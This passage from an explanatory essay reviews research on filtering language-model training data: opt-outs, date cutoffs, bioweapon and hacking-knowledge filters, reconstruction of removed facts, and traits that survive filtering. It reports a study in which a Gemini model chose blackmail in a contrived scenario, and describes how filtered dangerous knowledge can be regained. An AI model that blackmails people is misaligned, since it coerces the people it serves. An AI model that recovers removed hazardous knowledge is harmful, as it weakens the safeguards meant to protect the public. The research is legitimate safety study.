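Opt-outs matter more because some kinds of site make them more often than others. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets. Of the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023 the figures were 23% and under 5%.

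Publishers' opt-outs can skew what a model learns about a claim even if the training data still covers every topic. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pages about a health rumour, 900 pages on reputable sites reject it and 100 on misinformation sites repeat it. In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, as did 3.1% of the misinformation sites. If pages disappear at those rates, about 465 rejections and 97 repetitions remain, and the share of pages repeating the rumour rises from 10% to about 17%. This happens even though no one selected pages by what they said about the rumour, because the sites that rejected it were more likely to block the crawler.

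As with the deleted forums, the bias should be weaker when the text makes its source obvious. It would appear mainly when someone asks about the rumour without indicating where the question comes from, which is how most people ask.

The real tilt could be smaller than in this example. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues counted sites rather than pages, and didn't check what crawlers collected. Some sites also refuse to send pages to a crawler, whatever their robots.txt file permits. 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites did this to Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Quality filters may also remove unreliable pages later.

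The experiment by Fan and colleagues offers limited support for a tilt toward misinformation. Their filtered model was weak against false claims, as the tilt would predict, but they attribute this more simply to the loss of newspaper articles. Their corpus had also already been filtered for educational pages, so it probably contained little misinformation whose share could grow. A better test would be to train matched models on less selective web text and compare the probabilities they give to known rumours.

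In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) identified pages from state-owned and state-funded media in FineWeb, a large corpus built from Common Crawl. They separated outlets whose editorial line the state controls, such as Russia's RT, from independent ones such as the BBC. Among these pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, in two steps. Around 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets held steady. In late 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold, which Li and colleagues attribute to opt-outs, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

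Li and colleagues applied the outlets' 2025 classification to every year, although America's international broadcasters had only just moved into the controlled group. With the 2022 classification, the share still rises from 33% to 82%. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, so the effect on most subjects is probably slight, though it could be larger where official outlets are the main source. In the part of the data that Li and colleagues analysed, Russia's controlled outlets had 215,984 distinct English articles and Ukraine's had 4,066. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia annexed it. State media supplied 17.8% of all web pages in Uyghur, and more than half of those state media pages came from controlled outlets.

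### Models whose text stops at a date

Every language model's training text ends at some date. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tested the effect of this limit in *Pretrainer's Guide* (2023) by pretraining models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 and testing them on tasks with texts from different years. The models did worse when the pretraining text and the test came from different periods, and further training on the task didn't make up the loss.

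Other researchers deliberately choose a much earlier cutoff date. Historians want a model with no information about how events turned out, and economists want to test a model's forecasts on events whose results aren't in its training data. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from digitised books.

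They gave this and other historical models short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, each followed by its year, and measured the surprise per byte:

surprise = −log₂ P(description and year) / length in bytes

The historical models' surprise rose for events after their cutoff dates, while that of Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed comparatively flat. The rise shows that the date limit changed the models' probabilities, but it isn't a clean measure of their knowledge, for two reasons. The descriptions came from Wikipedia, so those of later events use words that are rare or absent in the training data of a model with a 1913 cutoff. The measured text also includes the year itself.

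*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a test for a model of classical Chinese. The test avoids much of this problem by using chronicles that historians compiled after the model's cutoff but that cover years before and after it, so the style stays much the same from year to year while the events change. To allow for some years being harder to predict than others, the test compares how well the model predicts the text with how well a modern model, Qwen2.5, does.

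Luo and colleagues also asked the models whether they knew about each event and in what year it happened. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text leaked into the training data. Such leaks are common because libraries and scanning projects add modern text to old books. One model they mention, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, outputs "Digitized by Google". Another, Talkie-1930, correctly named the American president of 1936. This might be luck, since Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, but Luo and colleagues count it as a leak.

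None of this is evidence that a model can detect that its training text stops at some date. High surprise at an account of 1945 means that the model assigns the words a low probability, as it would for a garbled sentence about 1845. The recall test measures correct answers, so it doesn't distinguish a response of "I don't know" from a made-up story. The *Lüshi-1840* developers hold that a base model, which has had only pretraining, cannot report its own cutoff, and that questioning a model tests its ability to follow instructions along with its knowledge. The cutoff isn't sharp in the data either. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from 1800 to 1900, so coverage thins out before it ends.

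### Selection by viewpoint, source and time

The three rules remove different things and so produce different errors.

| Rule | What disappears | What remains | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By viewpoint | Statements on one side of a dispute | The subject, as the other side describes it | The wrong odds between the two sides |
| By source | Everything from certain sites | Mostly the same subjects, from other sites | Claims that lean towards the remaining sites |
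| By time | Everything written after a date | Earlier subjects, without later accounts of them | Outdated answers, and no evidence about later events |

Censorship by viewpoint removes texts because of what they say, while opt-outs and date limits remove them because of who published them or when they were written. A date limit leaves no texts from the later period, so none can be given extra weight to make up for the missing ones. The limit applies to when a text was written, not to when the events in it happened, so a model trained only on text up to 1913 learns from contemporary reports of the American Civil War but not from the research historians have done on it since 1913.

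Developers can repair some of these gaps more easily than others. They usually know a page's address and roughly when a crawler collected it, so they can estimate how much text is missing from a source or period. Censorship leaves no such record outside the censor's office, and some text is missing because people never dared to write it.

Common Crawl obeys opt-outs when it visits a site but keeps the pages it collected earlier, as Fan and colleagues point out. The corpus can therefore still contain 2019 reporting from a newspaper that opted out in 2024. Unless the developer removes those older pages, a model trained on the corpus may learn about 2019 from that newspaper and about 2025 from sites that still allow the crawler.

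## Missing facts

When a newspaper opts out, most of the facts it reported stay in the corpus, because other sites repeat them. A filter that targets a subject removes those repetitions too, so it can leave a model without the facts. EleutherAI's experiment in removing weapons-related biology from training data gives the fullest public account of such a filter and its effects.

### How much the filtered model still knew

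EleutherAI trained each of its models on 550 billion tokens in two stages. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion were half web pages and half material such as academic papers, Wikipedia and exercises in following instructions, a mix chosen partly to make the unfiltered model do well on the biology exam. The strict filter, which used only the word list, deleted 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so every model trained on the same number of tokens and the differences between them can't be due to less training.

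The exam, WMDP-Bio, can be answered well above chance without reading the questions. Random guessing among its four options scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. EleutherAI also showed three larger open-weight models the answer options without the questions, and they chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. If their successes were unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 14%, so they were evidently responding to the same cues.

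EleutherAI therefore built two stricter tests. One keeps the 868 questions that at least one of the three models got wrong without seeing the question. The other is a fill-in test of 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The researchers calculated the probability the model gives each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. They left out questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with the answer "all of the above".

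The last column of the table shows what share of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing remained after strict filtering. Each value is the filtered model's score minus 25 points, divided by the unfiltered model's score minus 25 points.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Advantage over guessing that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| All multiple-choice | 52.8% | 39.9% | 54% |
| Guessable from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 50% |
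| Not guessable from the options | 43.2% | 34.7% | 53% |
| Fill-in | 36.3% | 24.4% | None |

Excluding the guessable questions lowers both models' scores but hardly changes the proportion lost. The filtered model lost 24 points on the 405 guessable questions. If the cues were only surface features such as length, it could have used them as well as the unfiltered model and would have lost little. A model probably needs some virology to notice that one option reads like a true statement and the others don't. If so, these questions test knowledge as well as exam technique.

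The format of the test matters much more. The filter appeared to remove about half of what the unfiltered model knew when the questions were multiple choice, and all of it when they were fill-in. A model that can see the options may rule some out using ordinary biology, which is harder in the fill-in format. But the fill-in test is also less sensitive. Even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing, and with 1,076 questions the filtered model could have kept up to about a fifth of that advantage without the test detecting it. Most likely, the filtered model had lost nearly all the specific facts but kept enough of the surrounding biology to make educated guesses.

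Another possible explanation is that the filter removed practice material, leaving the model worse at exams in general. EleutherAI checked this by giving the unfiltered model and a more mildly filtered one almost 99,000 extra documents of multiple-choice questions, screened with its word list. Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

Anthropic found a smaller effect with its filter for weapons information. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained matched pairs of models from scratch, drawing the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of training examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing, and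 filtering reduced that margin by 2.9 points.

The fall is several times the stated error of 0.4 points, so it is probably real. Some of the remaining 5.8 points may come from cues in the options, since the post doesn't mention a version of the test without those cues. EleutherAI also preferred its filter to delete too much rather than too little, while Anthropic reported the result for a threshold at which scores didn't drop significantly on any of its tests of harmless abilities.

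### Where the cut falls

To make its word list, EleutherAI had a language model pick out technical terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological weapons. EleutherAI kept a term if at least 40% of its uses in the labelled biology papers came from those 15,000. A term could therefore appear more often in harmless papers than in the weapons-relevant ones and still be on the list. A published sample includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics".

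On a test set made from such papers and rewritten versions of them, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Given its overall accuracy of 69%, this means it flagged about half of the harmless documents, most of which were general biology. Relevant documents made up over 40% of the test set but are far rarer on the web, so a much larger share of what the list deleted from the actual corpus must have been harmless.

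This loss barely showed up on general tests. On three tests of common sense and reading, the strictly filtered model scored within a point of the unfiltered one. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, it fell from 44.9% to 43.2%, which EleutherAI calls a slight regression. The drop may well be real, because it varied with the filtering method. Of the four filtered models EleutherAI trained, the two that used the word list alone in the last, science-heavy stage both scored 43.2%, while the two that let a classifier overrule the list at that stage scored 43.9% and 44.8%. MMLU includes biology and virology, so the drop is consistent with the claim that unrelated abilities were unharmed. But it suggests that the model lost something outside the filter's target, and an immunology exam might have shown a larger loss.

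Most of that loss seems to have been unnecessary, because deleting the documents that the classifier would have kept barely reduced the model's knowledge of the removed subject any further. The model whose filter used the classifier in both stages scored 35.3% on the questions that can't be guessed from the options and 25.7% on the fill-in test, compared with 35.4% and 24.4% for the strictly filtered model in the same comparison. (The paper gives slightly different scores for the strictly filtered model in different tables.)

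Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that performance dropped first in the same neighbouring subjects. When they lowered the filtering threshold too far, the model mainly got worse at harmless chemistry and biology. Mathematics results went up at some thresholds and down at others, so they were too noisy to interpret.

Chen and colleagues' experiments also show how hard it is to predict what a filter will remove. They had no labelled documents, so they asked language models to write harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and harmful ones by answering weapons questions. The best classifier on this set was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions about what to flag. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 for a much smaller model trained on labelled examples. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so one filter they tried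 ran the small model first and Sonnet second. This two-step filter failed, and the model pretrained with it did slightly better on the weapons questions than the model pretrained with no filter. The small classifier worked when used alone. The researchers suggest that real web documents differ too much from the generated ones, and that what counts as harmful is easier to learn from examples than from a description.

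Both projects built or chose their filters using material related to the exam. EleutherAI took its word list from a collection of papers that includes those the exam questions were based on, and Anthropic chose among its classifiers partly by how well they detected answers to WMDP questions. A near-random score therefore shows that a filter removed the kind of material the exam covers. A dangerous fact from another branch of biology, described in words that aren't on the list, could have remained in the corpus without affecting the score.

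### Facts in the prompt and false facts in training

A model that lacks a fact may still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it. EleutherAI took 1,000 abstracts from the papers on the removed subject and had another AI model write a multiple-choice question about each. The filtered model scored close to random guessing without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in its prompt. EleutherAI suggests the small remaining gap may exist because the best answers combine information in the prompt with what a model already knows.

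So the filter had removed the facts but not the vocabulary and reading ability needed to understand them. The ordinary biology left in the corpus apparently supplied enough of both. The test was easy, however, because EleutherAI asked for questions that would be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Passing it doesn't show that the model could follow a long technical argument about viruses or notice an error in one.

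A model connected to a search engine can therefore regain much of the information the filter removed. EleutherAI points out that a company running its own model could give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

EleutherAI also tried to deepen the model's ignorance by teaching it falsehoods. It had an AI model rewrite the papers on the removed subject in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other changed the text drastically and filled it with high-school cell biology. Mixing these documents into the last stage of training slightly slowed the model's relearning of the subject, as measured by the multiple-choice test, but tended to raise its scores on the other tests.

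EleutherAI offers two guesses about why the false documents seemed to teach true facts. The documents may have made the model familiar enough with the language of the field to exploit cues in the exam. And because the AI model that rewrote the papers handled each one separately, the errors probably didn't add up to a consistent false account that the trained model could learn. A falsified paper also still shows which viruses, genes and techniques belong together, which is sometimes enough to choose between four answers. Deleting a paper removes those associations along with the facts, so deletion is better than falsifying at keeping a model ignorant, at least when the falsifying is as unsystematic as it was here.

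### Proteins with a clear boundary

Nobody can say exactly which English text counts as weapons-related biology, but databases record which organism each protein comes from. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used these records to test a filter with a known boundary. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by filling in hidden amino acids. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

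Removing viral proteins from the training data worsened predictions almost only for viral proteins. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms. At 650 million parameters, it raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, which means the model gave the correct amino acid a probability about 15% lower on average. The loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008 in either direction at any model size, which is a change of less than 1% in probability.

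The effect grew with the size of the model, as it did when other researchers filtered medical text from small language models. Larger models didn't infer enough from other proteins to make up for the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues tested this by asking the models to rank mutations by their effect on a protein and comparing the rankings with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered version and by 0.071, or 36% as much, in the version trained without viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, the filtered version gained 99% as much as the unfiltered one. There were only 31 sets of viral measurements, so the 36% could be anywhere from 13% to 60%.

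Filtering harmed predictions for some virus families much more than for others. For the 3-billion-parameter model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the damage to amino-acid prediction among families with enough test sequences. On the mutation test, the correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses and by 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The filter had removed both families, but the unfiltered model predicted retroviruses better than any other family, so there was more for filtering to remove. Someone who saw only the average fall of 0.124 might wrongly conclude that the filter had made the model much worse at influenza.

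This also explains why narrow filters had such large effects. Removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans deleted 0.11% of the database entries, compared with 4.8% for the broadest filter. At 650 million parameters, that small deletion still raised loss on viral proteins by nearly two-thirds as much as the broadest filter did. The narrow filters barely affected the families left in the data. The model had evidently learned about each family mainly from that family's own sequences.

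A filter for one disease will probably remove facts about other diseases too, and leave passing mentions of the targeted disease elsewhere. A page about one virus often compares it with several others, and a textbook chapter covers dozens.

Further training on the removed families also reversed nearly all of the losses, with a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. Even permitted data helped somewhat. Training only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised the filtered model's average correlation for viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, though by less, so the filtered one was still 0.091 behind. Part of the original gap therefore reflected weaker use of general knowledge about proteins in this task, which the permitted data could improve.

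Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some differences between sizes may be due to chance. These models also learned statistical regularities in sequences rather than facts that anyone could look up, which limits the comparison with language models.

### Hacking as a skill

The biology exam includes questions about details such as which mutations researchers saw in a particular experiment. Such facts appear in few documents, and nobody could deduce them from the rest of biology. EleutherAI suspects that filtering works well for such precise knowledge and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. It may also work poorly for practical skills.

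In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of nearly 3 trillion parameters, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the released model solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, K3. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept five-sixths of the other version's improvement over K3.

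Unlike EleutherAI, Moonshot AI did its filtering after pretraining. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further post-training, so the model started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed the material from both the later training text and the tasks on which the model practises for rewards, but kept general coding.

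The most likely explanation for the small drop is that much of the skill comes from general programming ability. Moonshot hasn't tested this directly, but the design of the test supports it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model receives a program's source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. Most of the facts it needs are therefore provided, as in EleutherAI's test with the abstracts. The model still has to read code closely, work out what the program will do with an unexpected input, and try again when an attempt fails, but ordinary debugging teaches all of these skills.

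Moonshot's own explanation fits this less well. Maier says the company attributed the growth in hacking ability to security content in its general training text and security exercises in the practice tasks. If those had been the main causes, removing them should have undone most of the improvement. Perhaps the filter missed much of the material, or K3's earlier training had already provided the essentials and the model only needed to become a better programmer to use them.

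Training two matched models from scratch, one with security text and one without, could separate these explanations. If the skill comes mainly from general programming text, the filtered model should do badly on questions about known attacks but much better on hands-on tasks where it can read the code. It would still be hard to decide what to filter. A page about how a program lays out its memory can help a reader prevent an overflow or cause one, so a filter strict enough to remove the skill might also have to remove much of the text about programming.

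## What a model can infer about what is missing

Filters seldom remove every trace of a subject, and a model could use what is left in two ways. It might reconstruct some of the deleted content, or it might correct for the deletion by assuming that the kinds of thing a filter removes are more common than they appear in the remaining data. A model could do either without the other. For example, it could learn from court reports how investment fraud works but still underestimate how common it is, or it could estimate the rate correctly without knowing the methods.

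### Learning grammar without examples

The most tightly controlled experiments on reconstruction come from linguistics, where researchers can define fairly precisely what they delete. A sentence is direct evidence for a grammatical rule if it contains the construction the rule governs, and indirect evidence if it helps a learner work out the rule without containing that construction.

For *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues wrote 15 filters for a corpus of 3 million sentences from English Wikipedia. Each filter deleted the direct evidence for one construction. One, for example, removed every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". The remaining text still showed that verbs agree with their subjects and that such phrases can modify other nouns.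 The researchers then tested whether a model trained on that text gave the example sentence a higher probability with "doesn't" than with "don't", a test on which guessing would score 50%.

The study trained 160 small models. Half were transformers, the design behind today's language models, and half were LSTMs, an older design. On the constructions that the filters had removed, accuracy was on average 4.6 points lower for transformers and 5.4 points lower for LSTMs than after training on unfiltered text. The filter for sentences like the one about the sketch lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for transformers and 23.2 points for LSTMs.

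These averages make reconstruction look a little easier than it was, because the models had never learned some of the rules. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same kind of transformer, trained on the same unfiltered text, scored only 31% on questions such as "Should I ever join?". As with the influenza proteins, the filter had little knowledge to remove.

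Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied where models' knowledge of one rare construction comes from. English normally uses "five beautiful days" but also allows "a beautiful five days". They found 2,448 examples of the second form in a corpus of 100 million words. To pass their test, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to each of four garbled versions, so guessing would score 6.25%. Models trained on the whole corpus scored about 70%, and models trained without the examples scored 47%. The search may have missed a few examples, but planting 300 examples of a scrambled version hardly changed the models' scores, so a few missed sentences probably don't explain the 47%.

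The researchers then also deleted related phrases, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way", which treat a plural quantity as a single thing. This made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average. Deleting a much larger amount of unrelated text caused a smaller drop. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the drop came from which text was missing, not how much.

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases might matter. Dai and colleagues instead searched for the indirect evidence with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training sentence counted for more. For each of the 15 constructions, they set aside the direct evidence and identified the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. Leaving these sentences out when training a new model lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 points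 more than leaving out 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

The influential sentences tended to resemble the missing construction more in structure than in vocabulary. One test measured whether a model preferred "themselves" to "itself" after a long subject about patients. An influential sentence for that rule was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." A filter that searched for the test's vocabulary would miss most sentences like this.

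For the five constructions with enough direct evidence to compare, deleting the 60,000 indirect sentences also did more harm than deleting 60,000 direct ones. This doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more in general, because the indirect sentences were the most influential of more than two million, while the direct ones were chosen at random.

Models don't always generalise this well. Dai and colleagues cite several failures, and describe the generalisation in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) as weak. Grammar is also unusually easy to infer, because a few rules shape nearly every sentence. The experimental details that EleutherAI's filter removed don't follow from the rest of biology in this way.

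### Piecing together a hidden fact

Some facts do leave a pattern in other text. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out a fact that no single document stated. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities. Each statement gave the distance between a hidden city, identified only by a number such as "City 50337", and a known city at least 2,000 km away. When asked which city the number stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

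In another test, the models learned how biased a coin was from the results of individual flips. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, so the models must have combined evidence from many documents.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but Treutlein and colleagues still called the ability unreliable. They thought models of the time were unlikely to show it in safety-relevant situations, which would require much more complex inferences. The further training in their experiments also consisted entirely of hints, which in a web corpus would be scattered among irrelevant documents. Today's models are far stronger, so the 2024 failures are a poor guide to what they can do.

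The experiment also differs from pretraining on a filtered corpus because the models already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. If a filter had removed every mention of Paris from pretraining, the distances would still have determined a location, but the model would have known of no city there and nothing about its food. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a later study of how models explain new examples using facts from earlier training, also depends on those facts having been in the data.

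### Unsafe pictures from safe ones

Image generators can combine things that never appeared together in their training pictures. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on sets of captioned, AI-generated pictures with different shares of unsafe content, such as violence, nudity and hate. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to elicit unsafe pictures. The table covers the sets with roughly 7 to 9 million pictures each.

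| Training pictures | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|
| None flagged by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| None flagged by the main classifier | 16.6% |
| Unfiltered, 1.2% flagged | 20.6% |
| Flagged pictures repeated until they made up 9.6% | 26.4% |

On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of each model's pictures were unsafe, regardless of its training data. The figures in the table therefore show what people can get a model to draw if they try, not what it usually draws.

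Pictures that the filter missed explain only part of the 16.6%. Among the pictures that passed the main classifier, at least two of the other three classifiers labeled 1.0% unsafe. Since adding 1.2% of flagged pictures raised the unsafe output by about 4 points, the missed ones might account for 3 or 4 points. This is close to the 3-point drop from using the stricter filter.

Friedrich and colleagues suggest that most of the rest comes from composing unsafe scenes out of safe elements. They infer this by ruling out other causes, so it is plausible but not directly shown. The results by category are consistent with it, since nudity and sexual content closely followed the share of unsafe training pictures, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship. A model probably has to be trained on pictures of nudity to draw it, but it could assemble a hateful scene from ordinary people,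 gestures and symbols.

The text encoder, a separately trained component that converts the prompt into numbers, also contributes. Filtering the pictures doesn't change what the encoder learned from its own training data. When the model was trained on the filtered pictures, replacing CLIP's text encoder with a version retrained for safety lowered the unsafe share from 14.7% to 9.6%. Some of the content that the model seemed to reconstruct may therefore have come from the encoder.

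The share of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 flagged pictures, 20.6% of the output was unsafe when the training set held 8 million pictures, and 26.2% when it held 1 million. This fits the selection formula, since a model learns proportions. But further training on a small set of entirely safe pictures raised the unsafe share of the main filtered model's output from 16.6% to 25.3%. Friedrich and colleagues think this training may have made the model better at producing realistic pictures, including unsafe ones.

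### Traits that survive filtering

A behaviour can also return after developers filter it out of post-training data. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, from June 2026, examines this in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example answers, often written by another model. It studies three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year was 2026, choosing blackmail in a contrived scenario, and expressing negative emotion when repeatedly told it was wrong.

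Researchers trained a Gemini model that had not yet been post-trained on answers to 10,000 prompts collected for Olmo 3, an open model. The date confusion and the blackmail appeared when another Gemini model had written the answers, but largely disappeared when the answers came from Olmo's own training data or from two other companies' models. Pretraining had therefore not fixed these traits permanently.

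The researchers then selected the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on only these prompts removed the date confusion, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 prompts that involved role-play.

Dropping the date prompts makes the model extrapolate from thousands of other Gemini answers. This resembles the example of fraud in investment offers and charity appeals, where a network that has lost its examples of one subject relies on the nearest ones left. Replacing the answers with Olmo's instead gives the model examples of different behaviour, which can outweigh the extrapolation.

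The contents of the remaining Gemini answers are less clear. The researchers list seven hypotheses. One is that the filter misses mild versions of the trait, which the model then generalises. Another is that the model infers what kind of assistant would have written all the answers and takes on that assistant's other traits. Their results don't distinguish between these two. A third hypothesis comes from *Subliminal Learning*, which describes models passing on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits. The researchers consider this unlikely here because the effect is thought to require two models that started from the same initial weights, and these two didn't. Unlike the other traits, negative emotion depended on the choice of prompts and hardly at all on which model wrote the answers.

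These results don't transfer directly to pretraining. The answers all came from one model, so each could reflect that model's traits, whereas a web corpus has millions of authors. The results do suggest that deleting the clearest examples of a behaviour works poorly when the remaining data comes from the same source.

### Correcting for a known filter

A learner can correct for a deletion only if it has some information about the deletion rule. In the fraud example, a learner with the two retention rates could apply the odds rule in reverse. Dividing 60:665 by 0.20/0.95 gives 285:665, or 30%, the share in the original collection.

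A learner that doesn't know the rates has to assume something about them, and the same 725 texts fit very different answers.

| Assumed retention rate of fraud texts, relative to others | Implied fraud share before filtering |
|---|---|
| Equal | 8.3% |
| Half | 15% |
| 0.20/0.95, about a fifth | 30% |
| A twentieth | 64% |

Taking the corpus at face value amounts to choosing the first row. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) notes that ignoring this kind of selection generally distorts both estimates and measures of uncertainty. A learner that knew only that the filter removes fraud texts more often than others could still conclude that the original share of fraud texts was above 8.3%, but not by how much.

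The Monty Hall problem shows why the rule matters even when the evidence is fully visible. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find the car hidden behind one of them. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with no car behind it and offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door. In 300 games, the first choice is right about 100 times, so switching wins about 200.

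*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) discusses a variant called Monty Fall, in which the host slips on a banana peel and accidentally opens one of the other doors. In about 100 of the 300 games, the accident reveals the car. In the 200 where it doesn't, the first choice is right 100 times, so switching makes no difference. In both versions the contestant sees an open door with no car behind it, but should draw different conclusions. The statistician Glenn Shafer made the general point in his 1985 article *Conditional Probability* that updating on evidence requires a protocol specifying what one might have learned instead.

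A filtered corpus is like the open door, because what its 8.3% of fraud texts implies depends on the rule that left them there.

People often fail to account for missing data even when they know the rule that hid it. In experiments from the economist Benjamin Enke's 2020 paper *What You See Is All There Is*, participants estimated an average after a rule had hidden some of the numbers. A substantial fraction averaged only the numbers they could see, and for many of them the missing numbers apparently didn't come to mind.

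### Whether language models make the correction

Language models can do at least some of the reasoning when the prompt describes the situation. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested models on problems in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. If the effect has occurred, learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely. People adjust too little, but most of the models adjusted more than people did. Berkson's hospital example has the same structure, with admission as the shared effect.

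Other tests deal more directly with selection. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) gives models data with a false correlation caused by selection, as in Berkson's paradox. For full credit, a model has to identify the selection, propose a valid correction such as weighting, and conclude that the two variables are unrelated. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test for survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the cases that made it through a selection. The test measures how much a model overrates a characteristic that is about equally common among good and bad candidates.

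A model may also answer a famous puzzle correctly from memory. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a disguised version of the Monty Hall problem to guard against this. One door hides a car and two hide sheep, but the contestant wants the more valuable sheep, and the host can't tell the sheep apart. The host opens a door the contestant didn't choose and reveals the ordinary sheep. In 600 games, the contestant first picks the valuable sheep 200 times, and the host always reveals the ordinary one. The contestant picks the car another 200 times, and the host reveals the ordinary sheep in half of those. Staying therefore wins 200 of the 300 games in which the host reveals the ordinary sheep, so a model that has only memorised "always switch" will get it wrong.

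In all these tests, the prompt supplies the data or describes how someone selected it. Correcting for a filter on the model's own training data is harder, because the model has to infer that its estimates of what is common came from a selected sample. McMilin points out that people know both Wikipedia and the world outside it, so they can see how Wikipedia's choice of subjects links gender to date of birth. A model trained only on selected text has nothing to compare that text with, so it learns the link as if it held everywhere.

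The surviving text may contain clues about what is missing. A court report can quote a swindler's letter that the filter deleted, and a paper can cite another paper that is gone. But any web crawl misses many pages for ordinary reasons, so a reference to a missing document is weak evidence of a filter, and it doesn't show how many similar documents were lost.

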